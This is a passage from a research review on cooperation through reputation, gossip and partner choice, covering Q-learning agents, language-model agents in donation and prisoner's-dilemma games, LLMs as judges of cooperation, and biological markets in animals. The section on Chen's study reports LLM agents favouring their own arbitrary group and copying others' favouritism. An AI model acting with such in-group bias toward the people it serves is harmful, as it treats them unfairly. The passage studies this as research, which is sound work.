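| Stern judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 97% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 88% | 60% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 85% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Shunning | Shunning | 33% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

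Only stern judging in both kinds of encounter gave learners high cooperation and near equality. Shunning between groups produced slightly more cooperation but a larger gap between them. With shunning in both kinds of encounter, the groups were almost equal because both got very little. Cooperation under stern judging averaged 65 per cent, well below the predicted 97, although Smit and Santos describe it as close to the predicted level.

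Simple standing fell furthest short of its prediction. Its cooperation rate of 9 per cent is close to the exploration rate of 0.1, so these learners had probably settled on defection.

### Why the majority decides

Because partners meet at random, majority members play with their own group 90 per cent of the time and minority members only 10 per cent. The rule for encounters between groups therefore applies to 90 per cent of a minority member's actions as a donor. When stern judging applies within groups and simple standing between them, the majority learns mostly under stern judging, the stricter rule, and the minority mostly under simple standing, which failed to teach cooperation. This may explain why this pair of rules led to low fairness, though the published averages do not show which group earned less.

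In the stability analysis, which used b = 5c, the minority cannot stably cooperate, even among its own members, if the majority always defects. The majority can stably cooperate even if the minority always defects. A good label is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to its holder if only minority members respond to it, which is less than the cost of 1, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if only majority members do. By the same arithmetic, a minority could sustain cooperation on its own once it made up more than a fifth of the population.

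Smit and Santos varied the majority's share between 52 and 90 per cent, but only in the analysis. Under rules that ignored groups, every outcome that was stable at 52 per cent was still stable at 90 per cent, but under rules that distinguished between groups, some were not. The Q-learners always played in groups of 45 and 5, so the effect of group size on learning is unknown.

Some stable outcomes are highly cooperative but extremely unequal. In one, majority members help only one another and minority members help nobody. Donors then help in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of encounters, yet the minority earns nothing. Better information would not change this. A minority member that starts helping gains nothing, because the majority refuses to help it whatever its label, and a majority member that helps an outsider loses c and gets nothing in return. This kind of discrimination needs a rule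 that permits it and the participation of both groups, since group-blind strategies in one group were never stable alongside discriminating strategies in the other.

The measure of fairness also depends on how large the benefit of help, b, is relative to its cost, c. Suppose both groups receive help 90 per cent of the time, but majority members give it 95 per cent of the time and minority members 45 per cent. At b = 5c, the majority earns 3.55 and the minority 4.05, a fairness of 0.88. At b = 1.25c, with the same behaviour, they earn 0.175 and 0.675, a fairness of 0.26.

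### Language models that favour their group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied favouritism in language-model agents. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate one-off decisions, and Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

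Chen varied the stakes by adding an option for agents to keep points. The group name alone produced strong favouritism when agents could only divide the points between others. When they could keep some, the group name had less effect, and what they had seen in the ten rounds mattered more.

| Model | Group name alone: no cost | Group name alone: giving costs points | Added by history: no cost | Added by history: giving costs points |
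|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Earlier studies of language models used decisions in which the agent gave up nothing, which probably exaggerated the effect of the name. In those studies, the name alone produced close to the maximum favouritism in many models, so history could add little.

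Chen replaced the history with scripts to find out which parts of it mattered. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent had to judge had always given it 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the outsider had always given it 8 to 10. The table reports the level of favouritism when agents lost points by giving and Chen hid the group names at the moment of decision.

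| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Even splits | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra agents showed no favouritism in unscripted play because they split the points evenly from the start and so never saw anything else to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

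Reputation reduced the bias and reversed it in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, which gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider. The four smallest models still preferred the stingy insider. When the group names were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also went back to slightly favouring the insider. The scripted records were extreme, so the test does not show how agents would weigh a mixed record against a group name.

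An agent's record, good or bad, also had little effect on how anyone else was treated. When a member of an agent's own group cheated, the cheat's share fell to zero on fourteen models, but on fourteen models the agent's favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than a point. Agents even favoured strangers who carried the group's name and had no record.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Each condition had only four to eight groups of agents, and rewording the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. The game did not reward favouritism. Decisions were one-off, so an agent that cared only about its points would have kept all ten. The favouritism therefore reflects habits the models already had or picked up from the log.

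### When the evidence never arrives

Favouritism that began as a sensible guess can also last because it stops an agent from gathering evidence. The cooperator in the earlier example earns 2.4 on average from its own group and 1.5 from outsiders. If outsiders improved until 90 per cent of them cooperated, it could earn 2.7 on average from them, but a Q-learner that picks only insiders would never update its estimate for outsiders.

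If the agent picks a partner at random one time in ten and half the candidates are outsiders, it meets an outsider about every 20 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for outsiders needs about 14 meetings, or 280 rounds, to rise from 1.5 past 2.4. Public records would shorten this by letting the agent learn from games it did not play, but only if it checks the records of agents it is not inclined to choose.

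## Language-model agents that act on reputation

The Q-learners in the reputation experiments had to learn by trial and error what a label meant, and they usually learned to defect first. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about trust, gossip and betrayal before its first game, and it can interpret a partner's record written in ordinary words. It may therefore cooperate or defect from the first move without learning anything from the game.

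These agents also adapt differently. Their weights, the numbers set during training, stayed fixed in the experiments below. Only their input text changed, to include partners' records, the agents' own notes or advice from earlier agents.

### Strategies handed down between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a donation game over ten generations. Each agent began with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the program paired the agents at random, and one member of each pair chose how much of its holdings to give up, with the other receiving twice that amount. The agents then switched roles and moved on to new partners. No pair met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity, and the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be.

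Before playing, each agent wrote its own one-sentence strategy. Each donor saw the share of holdings that the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and what the agent that received that earlier gift had given one round before that. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies.

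Over five runs each, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer across generations on average, while GPT-4o populations grew slightly poorer in every run. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved and then collapsed.

Even populations of Claude agents failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. In the first generation of those two runs, agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their holdings, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to build cooperation, but five runs are too few to estimate that level.

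Two strategies from the tenth generation help explain the gap between models. One Claude agent planned to give 62 per cent at first, and then a weighted average of the donations it saw plus 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89 per cent. One GPT-4o agent planned to start at 6 per cent, give more only if somebody in the chain had given over 50 per cent, and never exceed 42 per cent. The table, which leaves out a few small adjustments, shows what would happen if all twelve agents followed the same strategy.

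| Strategy followed by everyone | Share given in each round | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0% | 10 |
| GPT-4o agent, generation 10 | 6% throughout | 14 |
| Claude agent, generation 1 | 40% throughout | 172 |
| Claude agent, generation 10 | 62%, 81%, then 89% | about 9,700 |
| Give everything | 100% | 30,720 |

Under the later Claude strategy, agents answer each donation with a larger one, so donations grow until they reach the limit. Under the GPT-4o strategy, no agent can give the 50 per cent that would prompt others to give more. The table also shows that final holdings, the study's main measure, magnify differences in generosity because gifts compound.

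The Claude strategy also punishes misers. An agent that never gave anything would receive about 25 per cent of its donors' holdings each time and end up with about 5,400 units. But an agent that always gave exactly 24 per cent would avoid the special penalty for giving less and end up with about 10,600 units, slightly more than the agents that followed the strategy.

### Punishment, and whether selection did the work

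In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer with this option, Gemini populations became much poorer, and the wealth of GPT-4o populations hardly changed. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent.

Claude agents punished others only about four times in the 7,200 encounters across all five runs. Punishment this rare is very unlikely to have raised cooperation directly. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and this threat alone may have raised cooperation, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

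When agents could see only one step of the chain of past donations, Claude agents cooperated less and Gemini agents lost their small gains. Cooperation therefore seems to benefit when agents know how a recipient's own partners behaved, which they need to judge whether a refusal to donate was justified. Vallinder and Hughes note that the longer chain may instead help by giving agents more information about how generous the population is.

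It is also unclear how much of the change across generations came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite any strategy to be more generous, donations will rise even if survival does not depend on behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes call this a possible mutation bias and did not test for it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a neutral condition without selection. A comparable condition in the donation game would let a random half of the agents survive.

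### Gossip as a source of cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors accurate records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues removed these records, so only the two players in a game knew what the donor had done. The recipient could then post a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Zhu and colleagues instructed the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, and after each game the agents reviewed their experience and the gossip. Here too, no pair met twice.

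Zhu and colleagues designed the conditions so that only the endless game with gossip has a cooperative equilibrium. If everyone knows which round is the last, defecting in that round is safe. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An endless game without gossip also leads to defection.

| Model | Cooperation in the endless game, no gossip | With gossip |
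|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as chat models and the others as reasoning models. With gossip, the two groups cooperated about equally often, at 87 and 85 per cent on average. They differed mainly when the incentives did not favour cooperation. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. These results support the paper's claim that reasoning models follow the incentives more closely, but they don't show that these models cooperate more. The estimates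 for Gemini, Qwen and Kimi are rough, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs.

Agents usually praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. In another test, an agent that always defected and never posted received less and less help as gossip about it accumulated.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agents' gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply. It partly recovered when the agents shared a convention that 1 was positive, but several models still did worse than with messages. The Q-learners had also struggled to agree on what a 0 or 1 meant. Words avoid this problem because every agent already interprets criticism as negative.

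In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gossip affected how much help agents got but not whom they met. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), agents also choose whom to deal with. Each agent in their system, RepuNet, keeps an opinion of every agent it has met or heard about, recorded as a sentence and a score from −1 to 1. It also keeps an opinion of itself, based on how it thinks others see it. After a game, it updates these opinions, may gossip about its partner, and decides whether to keep the tie. Hearing gossip can lead an agent to cut a tie but not to form one, because agents can connect only with others they have met.

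Ren, Fu and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a game of voluntary contributions to a shared resource, and an investment game based on trust. Without RepuNet, exploitation spread and cooperation broke down in all three. With it, cooperation lasted, reputable agents formed stable clusters, and agents with bad reputations became isolated. Removing any single component of RepuNet reduced cooperation, and sometimes caused it to collapse. Unlike people, the agents preferred to pass on good news about others.

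According to Zhu and colleagues, RepuNet's populations included agents with altruistic instructions. This would make cooperation easier to start, much as fixed discriminators did for the Q-learners. RepuNet also prompts agents to form opinions and reconsider their ties after each game, so its results do not show that agents would do this unprompted. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and tells agents that their ratings of partners will influence whom they play with later.

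### Why reputation worked less well than repetition

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. The six models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and gave its partner 2. Agents of different models played together, each instructed to maximise its own points.

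Without an arrangement to support cooperation, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before acting. The models that Vallinder and Hughes tested in 2024 cooperated more at the start, but they played a different game.

In the repetition setting, the same players met again and saw one another's last three moves. In the reputation setting, players changed partners every round and saw what a new partner had done in its last three games. In a fuller version, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8, high enough for rational agents to sustain cooperation. Another setting let players delegate their moves to a mediator, and another let them agree on payments that depended on what each did.

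In the table, 0 stands for the payoff if everyone defects and 1 for the payoff if everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The standard errors for reputation and repetition are between 0.10 and 0.14, so the difference between the two kinds of record could be noise. But a fuller record clearly did not help much. This conflicts with theory and with the older donation game, where a longer chain of information helped. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they worded it, may have done more harm than good.

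Reputation was weak because agents punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent therefore gained less from building a good record than the theory assumes.

Part of this may be due to timing. Partners have no history only in the first round, and by the second round an agent may already have met a defector and become less willing to cooperate with anyone. Comparing partners with and without a history in the same round would separate the effect of history from that of timing.

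Under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations agents gave for their moves mentioned uncertainty about what others intended, a far higher rate than under any other arrangement. Agents occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition but never under reputation. They seem to have treated a partner's cooperative record as information about the partner rather than as something that deserved a reward.

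Tewolde and colleagues' agents cooperated more under reputation when records were shorter and when another round was less likely, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. The second finding is odd, because a good reputation is worth less if the game is likely to end soon. Zhu and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they varied the discount factor. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the gossip passed judgement on the donor, and each agent dealt with others running on the same model. Tewolde and colleagues' agents had to judge others from a list of moves, made by models that might reason quite differently. Either difference could matter, and neither study varied them.

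Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested separately whether a model responds to others' reputations and whether it protects its own. In the first test, the agent meets a stranger with a high, medium or low public score, and the measure is how much more often it cooperates with highly rated strangers. In the second, the agent is told either that future opponents will see its choice or that nobody will. After testing small open models, they concluded that instruction-tuned models were often too compliant to resist exploitation, while reasoning models pursued short-term gains. A brief reminder to maximise total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more reciprocal, so at least some of their selfishness came from how they interpreted the task.

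### Language models as judges

People may also ask a language model to judge somebody else's conduct. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports how 21 models judged donors in 43,200 short scenarios. In each one, the donor helped or refused to help another person, for example with money or food. The prompt told the model whether it already thought well of the recipient and asked it to call the donor good or bad.

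Every model except the small Llama 2 7B generally rated people who helped good recipients favorably and people who refused to help them unfavorably. The models differed in how they rated behavior toward bad recipients. To test how these differences would affect cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people playing the donation game with b = 5c. The simulated people copied successful strategies, and all of them used the same assessment rule.

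| Assessment rule | Models with similar verdicts | Cooperation with public reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | Newer versions in most families are moving towards it | 75% |
| Image scoring | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Shunning | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mix it with image scoring | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. GPT-4o's verdicts on how people treated bad recipients were close to simple standing, but they led to little cooperation in the simulation because GPT-4o sometimes approved of people who refused to help good recipients. A model's verdicts also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names in the story, and more strongly with the situation.

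The ranking changed when each person held private opinions. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, as the analysis of stern judging under private assessment predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule supported only moderate cooperation, but it held up better because image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. Stern judging would therefore do best if everyone consulted one shared record, but worst if people ran separate copies of the judge that remembered different things.

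Pires and colleagues also tried to change the models' verdicts through instructions. When told that the aim was to maximise cooperation, every model they tested moved towards image scoring. That helps if reputations are private, but under public reputations image scoring produced much less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. Asking models to put themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect, making Llama 3.1 8B harsher and Phi-4 more lenient.

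The simulated people always accepted the model's rule and chose among only three strategies. Real users might reject a verdict that seems unfair, so the cooperation rates are better for comparing rules than for predicting cooperation in a real society.

### Judging conduct towards a group

Judging an action is harder when it affects several people at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied three-player public goods games in which everyone knows who has a good reputation. They searched for combinations of assessment rule and strategy that could resist every rival strategy. They found that 656 combinations supported some cooperation when the multiplier was 2. In all of the best 128, players contribute if both of the others are good, and players in good standing withhold if exactly one of the others is bad.

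Suppose three players can each contribute 1, and the group doubles the total and shares it equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If one defects, the two contributors gain 0.33 each and the defector gains 1.33. If the contributors also withhold, everyone gets 0, so each contributor loses 0.33 and the defector loses 1.33. Observers don't lower the contributors' reputations for punishing the defector this way.

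The principle works only if bad labels are rare. If 5 per cent of players are labelled bad, a player in a group of three has at least one bad partner in about 10 per cent of games. In a group of ten, this rises to 37 per cent, and a rule that stopped cooperation in all those games would lose much of the value of cooperating. Wei and colleagues confirmed the principle for groups of three and four. They also found that 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point, below which almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation, whereas in two-player games reputations always recover.

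Wei and colleagues then compared the behaviour of language models with this principle. The models moved towards punitive defection when they received richer social information, but they did not fully follow the principle.

### Whether the models only repeat game theory

The prisoner's dilemma and Tit-for-Tat appear in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating what it has read about such games. Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be over-represented in one model's training text and under-represented in another's. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because the game is simple and appears often in training text.

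The gossip experiment supports the objection. Judging by the scores that Zhu and colleagues report, each agent acted as donor only four times. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode cooperated every time, including in the first round, before anybody had posted any gossip, so it cannot have learned to do so from experience in the game. In games without gossip, the same model refused to cooperate every time, which is also the textbook answer.

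A language model that simply repeated the theory of cooperation should have done better in CoopEval. The theory of indirect reciprocity is as well known as that of repeated games, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under the fuller reputation record as well as under repetition. Yet the models they tested gained far less from reputation than from repetition. Zhu and colleagues found that explaining the equilibria to agents helped some weaker models but was not the main source of cooperation. These results suggest that a model can know the theory without being able to apply it to a stranger's record.

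The objection is weaker for behaviour that changes during an experiment. Agents that gradually stop helping a particular defector are responding to evidence that isn't in any textbook, and Chen's agents copied whatever their group had just done, whether or not it was generous. These agents are adapting to the text in their context, and the adaptation normally disappears when that text is removed. Strategies that agents pass on as advice last longer, but the model itself doesn't change.

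Selection can also act on the models themselves. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as weaker models such as GPT-4o and Qwen became less common, although no agent learned anything. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, so it is unknown whether the same pressure would make reputation more effective.

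Games that models cannot have read about, such as those with NormGym's arbitrary rules, would test the objection more directly. In the simulated market mentioned earlier, agents do not know the rules, so any improvement must come from selection, not strategic reasoning. A reputation game with invented payoffs and unfamiliar labels, played by agents whose weights change with their rewards, would also allow a direct comparison with the Q-learners.

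## How far the learned populations resemble biological markets

Animals that can choose their partners often behave like traders. Monkeys groom those that can give them something in return, and some caterpillars secrete nectar for ants that protect them. In *Biological Markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) proposed that supply and demand explain how generous such partners are, and they returned to the idea in 1995.

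A biological market has two classes of traders, such as ants and caterpillars, each with something the other wants. Traders compare offers from several partners. Members of the more numerous class compete to be chosen by offering more, so the exchange rate moves in favour of the scarcer class. The theory applies only where traders cannot take what they want by force or drive their rivals away.

### A market with one nest

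Noë and Hammerstein illustrate the theory with two invented animals. A snake guards its eggs in an open desert nest, where they overheat without shade. A bird can lay its own eggs in the nest and shade the snake's eggs with its tail. On average, 2 of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, 4 with a short-tailed bird and 6 with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place in the nest gains 6, minus 1 for a short tail or 3 for a long one. A bird without a place gains nothing and still loses the 1 or 3 for its tail.

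If only one bird applies, the snake does better by accepting it, however long its tail is, so the bird grows a short tail and ends up with 5. If two birds apply, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or either if the tails match. The table shows what a bird gets on average.

| Own tail | Rival has a short tail | Rival has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −1 |
| Long | 3 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where growing a short tail counts as cooperating. Competing to be generous to the snake is therefore a social dilemma for the birds. Because they cannot solve it, both grow long tails and average 0 instead of 2, while the snake gets 6 surviving eggs instead of 4.

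In a larger market, the outcome depends on how many birds there are per nest. Let x be the value of a place, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of a short and a long tail. If snakes can compare birds at little cost, short tails remain stable until the number of birds per nest exceeds roughly

(x − c₁) / (x − c₂)

With the numbers above, this is 5/3. If five birds compete for every three nests, a short-tailed bird finds a place 60 per cent of the time and averages 0.6 × 5 = 3. A long-tailed bird always finds a place and also gets 3. The formula assumes that a long tail reduces a bird's payoff only if the bird finds a place. With more birds per nest, long-tailed birds do better on average than short-tailed ones.

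### Grooming in exchange for apples

In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers* (2009), Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues tested the theory on two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. Grooming takes time that a monkey could spend foraging or watching for predators (National Geographic, *Monkeynomics*), so the amount of grooming can work like a price.

After seven months of observation, the researchers set up a container of apple pieces that only one low-ranking female in each group could open. The others then groomed her more, relative to how much she groomed them. When the researchers added a second container that another low-ranking female could open, the second female gained grooming too, and the first lost part of her gain. This happened in both groups. A press report, *Monkey economy works* (2009), puts the loss at half of her market value, while Fruteau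 and colleagues call it partial.

The experiment covered only four providers, but it is strong evidence because the researchers changed the supply of apples themselves. Observational studies leave more room for other explanations. In golden snub-nosed monkeys, for example, females initiated more grooming with males than males did with females. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2012), in *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys (Rhinopithecus roxellana)*, found that this imbalance grew with the number of females per male. That fits competition for males, but groups with more females may also differ in other ways.

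### Competing to look generous

Roberts (1998) argued in *Competitive altruism* that generosity can escalate if individuals differ in generosity and others can choose between them. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested this with pairs of people who could each donate up to 10 dollars, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then played with one of the two. Depending on the condition, the third person got a random partner without knowing about the donations, got a random partner and knew about the donations, or knew about the donations and chose the partner.

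People gave more when a third person could choose a partner from among them, and the most generous were chosen more often. Some people also faked generosity, and choosers became more sceptical when faking was especially profitable.

A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, did not replicate the extra effect of choice. People invested about as much when others could only observe them as when others could also choose them. The paper suggests this was because being chosen was worth less. In Barclay and Willer's game, being chosen gave access to new money, whereas in the later one the chosen player might receive nothing. If so, people, like the birds, compete only when being chosen is worth something.

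Chimpanzees show how bidding could arise by trial and error. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), one or two chimpanzees offered a share of eight grapes to another, who could accept only one offer. A proposer whose offer was rejected got nothing.

Chimpanzee proposers had a 57 per cent chance of ending a session with a higher offer than they began with when they had a rival, compared with 37 per cent when they did not. They raised their offers about half the time after a rejection, but only 29 per cent of the time after an acceptance. However, average offers were no higher with a rival, because proposers started lower. Chimpanzees also did not tend to match an offer that had just beaten theirs, although those who could see a rival's low offer before making their own outbid it more often than expected by chance.

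A Q-learner could learn to raise its offer after rejection in the same way, without knowing anything about its rivals. It would need several offers to choose from, which the prisoner's dilemma does not provide.

### Choosing a partner and controlling one

Partner control means making an existing partner cooperate, for example by retaliating or by direct punishment, while partner choice means switching to another partner. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that choosers need not give anything up to reward a helper, because being chosen is itself a reward. Punishers usually do lose something, and Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did not learn to punish when doing so left them worse off.

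*Biological trade and markets* points out that being deserted has much the same effect on a partner as being defected against, so partner switching and reciprocity overlap. People also seem to connect the two, since *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* finds that their readiness to reciprocate or punish depends on how easily they think others can switch partners.

Partner choice and partner control both affected agents' payoffs in the partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. An agent that defects once in a fully cooperative population loses 4.7 points, about 2.7 through partner choice and 2 through partner control.

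Cleaner fish eat parasites off other fish, called clients. Some clients have access to several cleaners and others to only one. According to *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, clients with several cleaners usually don't queue and don't return if a cleaner ignores them, while clients with only one do queue or return. Ueshima and colleagues' paired agents were like the clients with one cleaner, because leaving brought them no other partner. Ostracism did not start cooperation among them.

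Noë and Hammerstein left cheating out of their model, in which a bird cannot shorten its tail after the snake has accepted it. In the partner-selection experiments, an agent chosen for its last cooperative move can defect in the next game. These experiments therefore treat cheating and markets together, as Noë and Hammerstein suggested future models should.

### Cooperators are chosen more often

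Learning agents bear out this prediction. In the 2020 experiment, agents picked cooperators far more often than others, even while most agents were still defecting. Leung and colleagues counted how many of the 30 agents in a population selected each type of agent in an episode. Early in training under the Observer Model, about ten agents selected an agent that always cooperated. By the end, when most games ended in mutual cooperation, four did. Where agents knew only their own games and most defected, the number rose to 18 and then settled at about nine.

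Cooperators were therefore in greater demand when they were scarce, as in a market. When everyone cooperates, a good record no longer sets an agent apart, so selections spread more evenly.

### Whether cooperators earn more

The evidence that the learned populations resemble biological markets is mixed, because unconditional cooperators at first earned about as much as the other agents and earned more only after Tit-for-Tat had spread.

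Market theory doesn't predict that generous traders earn high payoffs, so this is less of a problem for the theory than it seems. Two long-tailed birds average a payoff of 0, and they keep their long tails only because a short tail would bring −1. In the learned populations too, an established cooperator keeps cooperating because it would lose by defecting.

The main difference is who benefits from competition for partners. Competition among the birds helps the snake and creates a dilemma that leaves the birds worse off. The learning agents all belong to one class and are both choosers and chosen, so the benefits of their cooperation go to other agents like them. Competition for partners helps them solve their dilemma, and each earns 3 per game instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

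### Generosity when others watch or choose

Separate experiments with learning agents come close to Barclay and Willer's conditions. In Son and colleagues' fixed networks, agents could see a neighbour's last move but could not choose their neighbours, and most populations with many ties ended in complete mutual defection. Leung and colleagues let agents choose partners. When agents knew only their own games, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent, but it rose above 40 per cent if both players in each game updated their selection networks. With the same updating and one observer per game, it exceeded 90 per cent. Being watched by those who will choose seems to matter for learners as it did for Barclay and Willer's participants. Reputation experiments show that agents can also cooperate without partner choice if they refuse to help those in bad standing, but learners often failed to reach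 cooperation this way.

Agents in these experiments came to cooperate more often, but they could not outbid one another, because a cooperator always gives another cooperator the same amount. Lin and colleagues' learner and Vallinder and Hughes's language-model agents could vary their gifts, but the program assigned their partners. None of these experiments therefore tested whether learners would escalate their generosity, as Roberts predicted.

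### What scarcity changes

None of the partner-choice experiments by Anastassacos, Leung, Russell, Fan and their colleagues closely resembles the vervet experiment, because none had two classes of traders or varied the number of traders in each. The payoff table also fixed the terms of trade, so scarcity could change how many agents wanted a cooperator but not what they gave in return.

In one respect, the results go against the market prediction. The scarce cooperators had nine selectors each, but most of these always defected, so the cooperators earned 0 from them. This happened because a selected agent could not refuse to play, so others could take its help without its consent, which Noë and Hammerstein's theory rules out. Agents that can opt out come closer to a market because they can stop helping a defector after one bad game.

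Being in a small group gave agents no advantage either. In Smit and Santos's stability analysis, a majority could refuse to help a minority of 5 in 50 and lose nothing. A scarce class has bargaining power only if it supplies something the other class cannot produce for itself, and here both groups offered the same help. Lei and colleagues' language-model market did have separate buyers and sellers, but prices were fixed and buyers could afford every product, so sellers had no reason to compete for buyers.

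### When searching costs something

The agents in the 2020 experiment compared all 19 candidates without losing any payoff. Noë and Hammerstein also analysed a market in which a chooser meets one candidate at a time and loses a substantial amount of payoff with each rejection. Poor offers and choosers that accept anything are then a stable combination for almost any number of candidates. When nearly all offers are poor, a chooser that rejects one loses payoff only to meet another poor one, and when choosers accept anything, candidates gain nothing by offering more. Good offers can also be stable if candidates outnumber choosers and a chooser loses less by rejecting an offer than the difference between a good and a poor one, but supply and demand no longer decide which outcome a market reaches.

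In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell and colleagues' agents created a search cost of this kind themselves. Strangers defected at first meetings, so changing partners meant earning 1 instead of 3 for a round. Most agents learned to stay, much like choosers who accept anything. But cooperation reached 75 per cent, because partners who stayed together could respond to each other's moves, which is partner control. Noë and Hammerstein's traders can't do this because they make only one exchange.

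An explicit fee for changing partners might have opposite effects at different stages. In Leung and Turrini's opting-out game, a defector earns 4 points more from a cooperator than from another defector. If one in 20 available partners cooperates, a defector that leaves another defector gains an average of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points in the next round. A fee of more than about 0.2 could therefore stop early defectors from learning to leave one another. In that experiment, it became common for agents to leave defectors before it became common for them to cooperate.

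Later on, a fee could protect cooperation. With a fee of 2, an agent that exploits a trusting stranger every round would earn only as much as a steady cooperator. By this arithmetic, deterring exploiters would take a fee about ten times as large as the one that would discourage the first defectors from looking for better partners.
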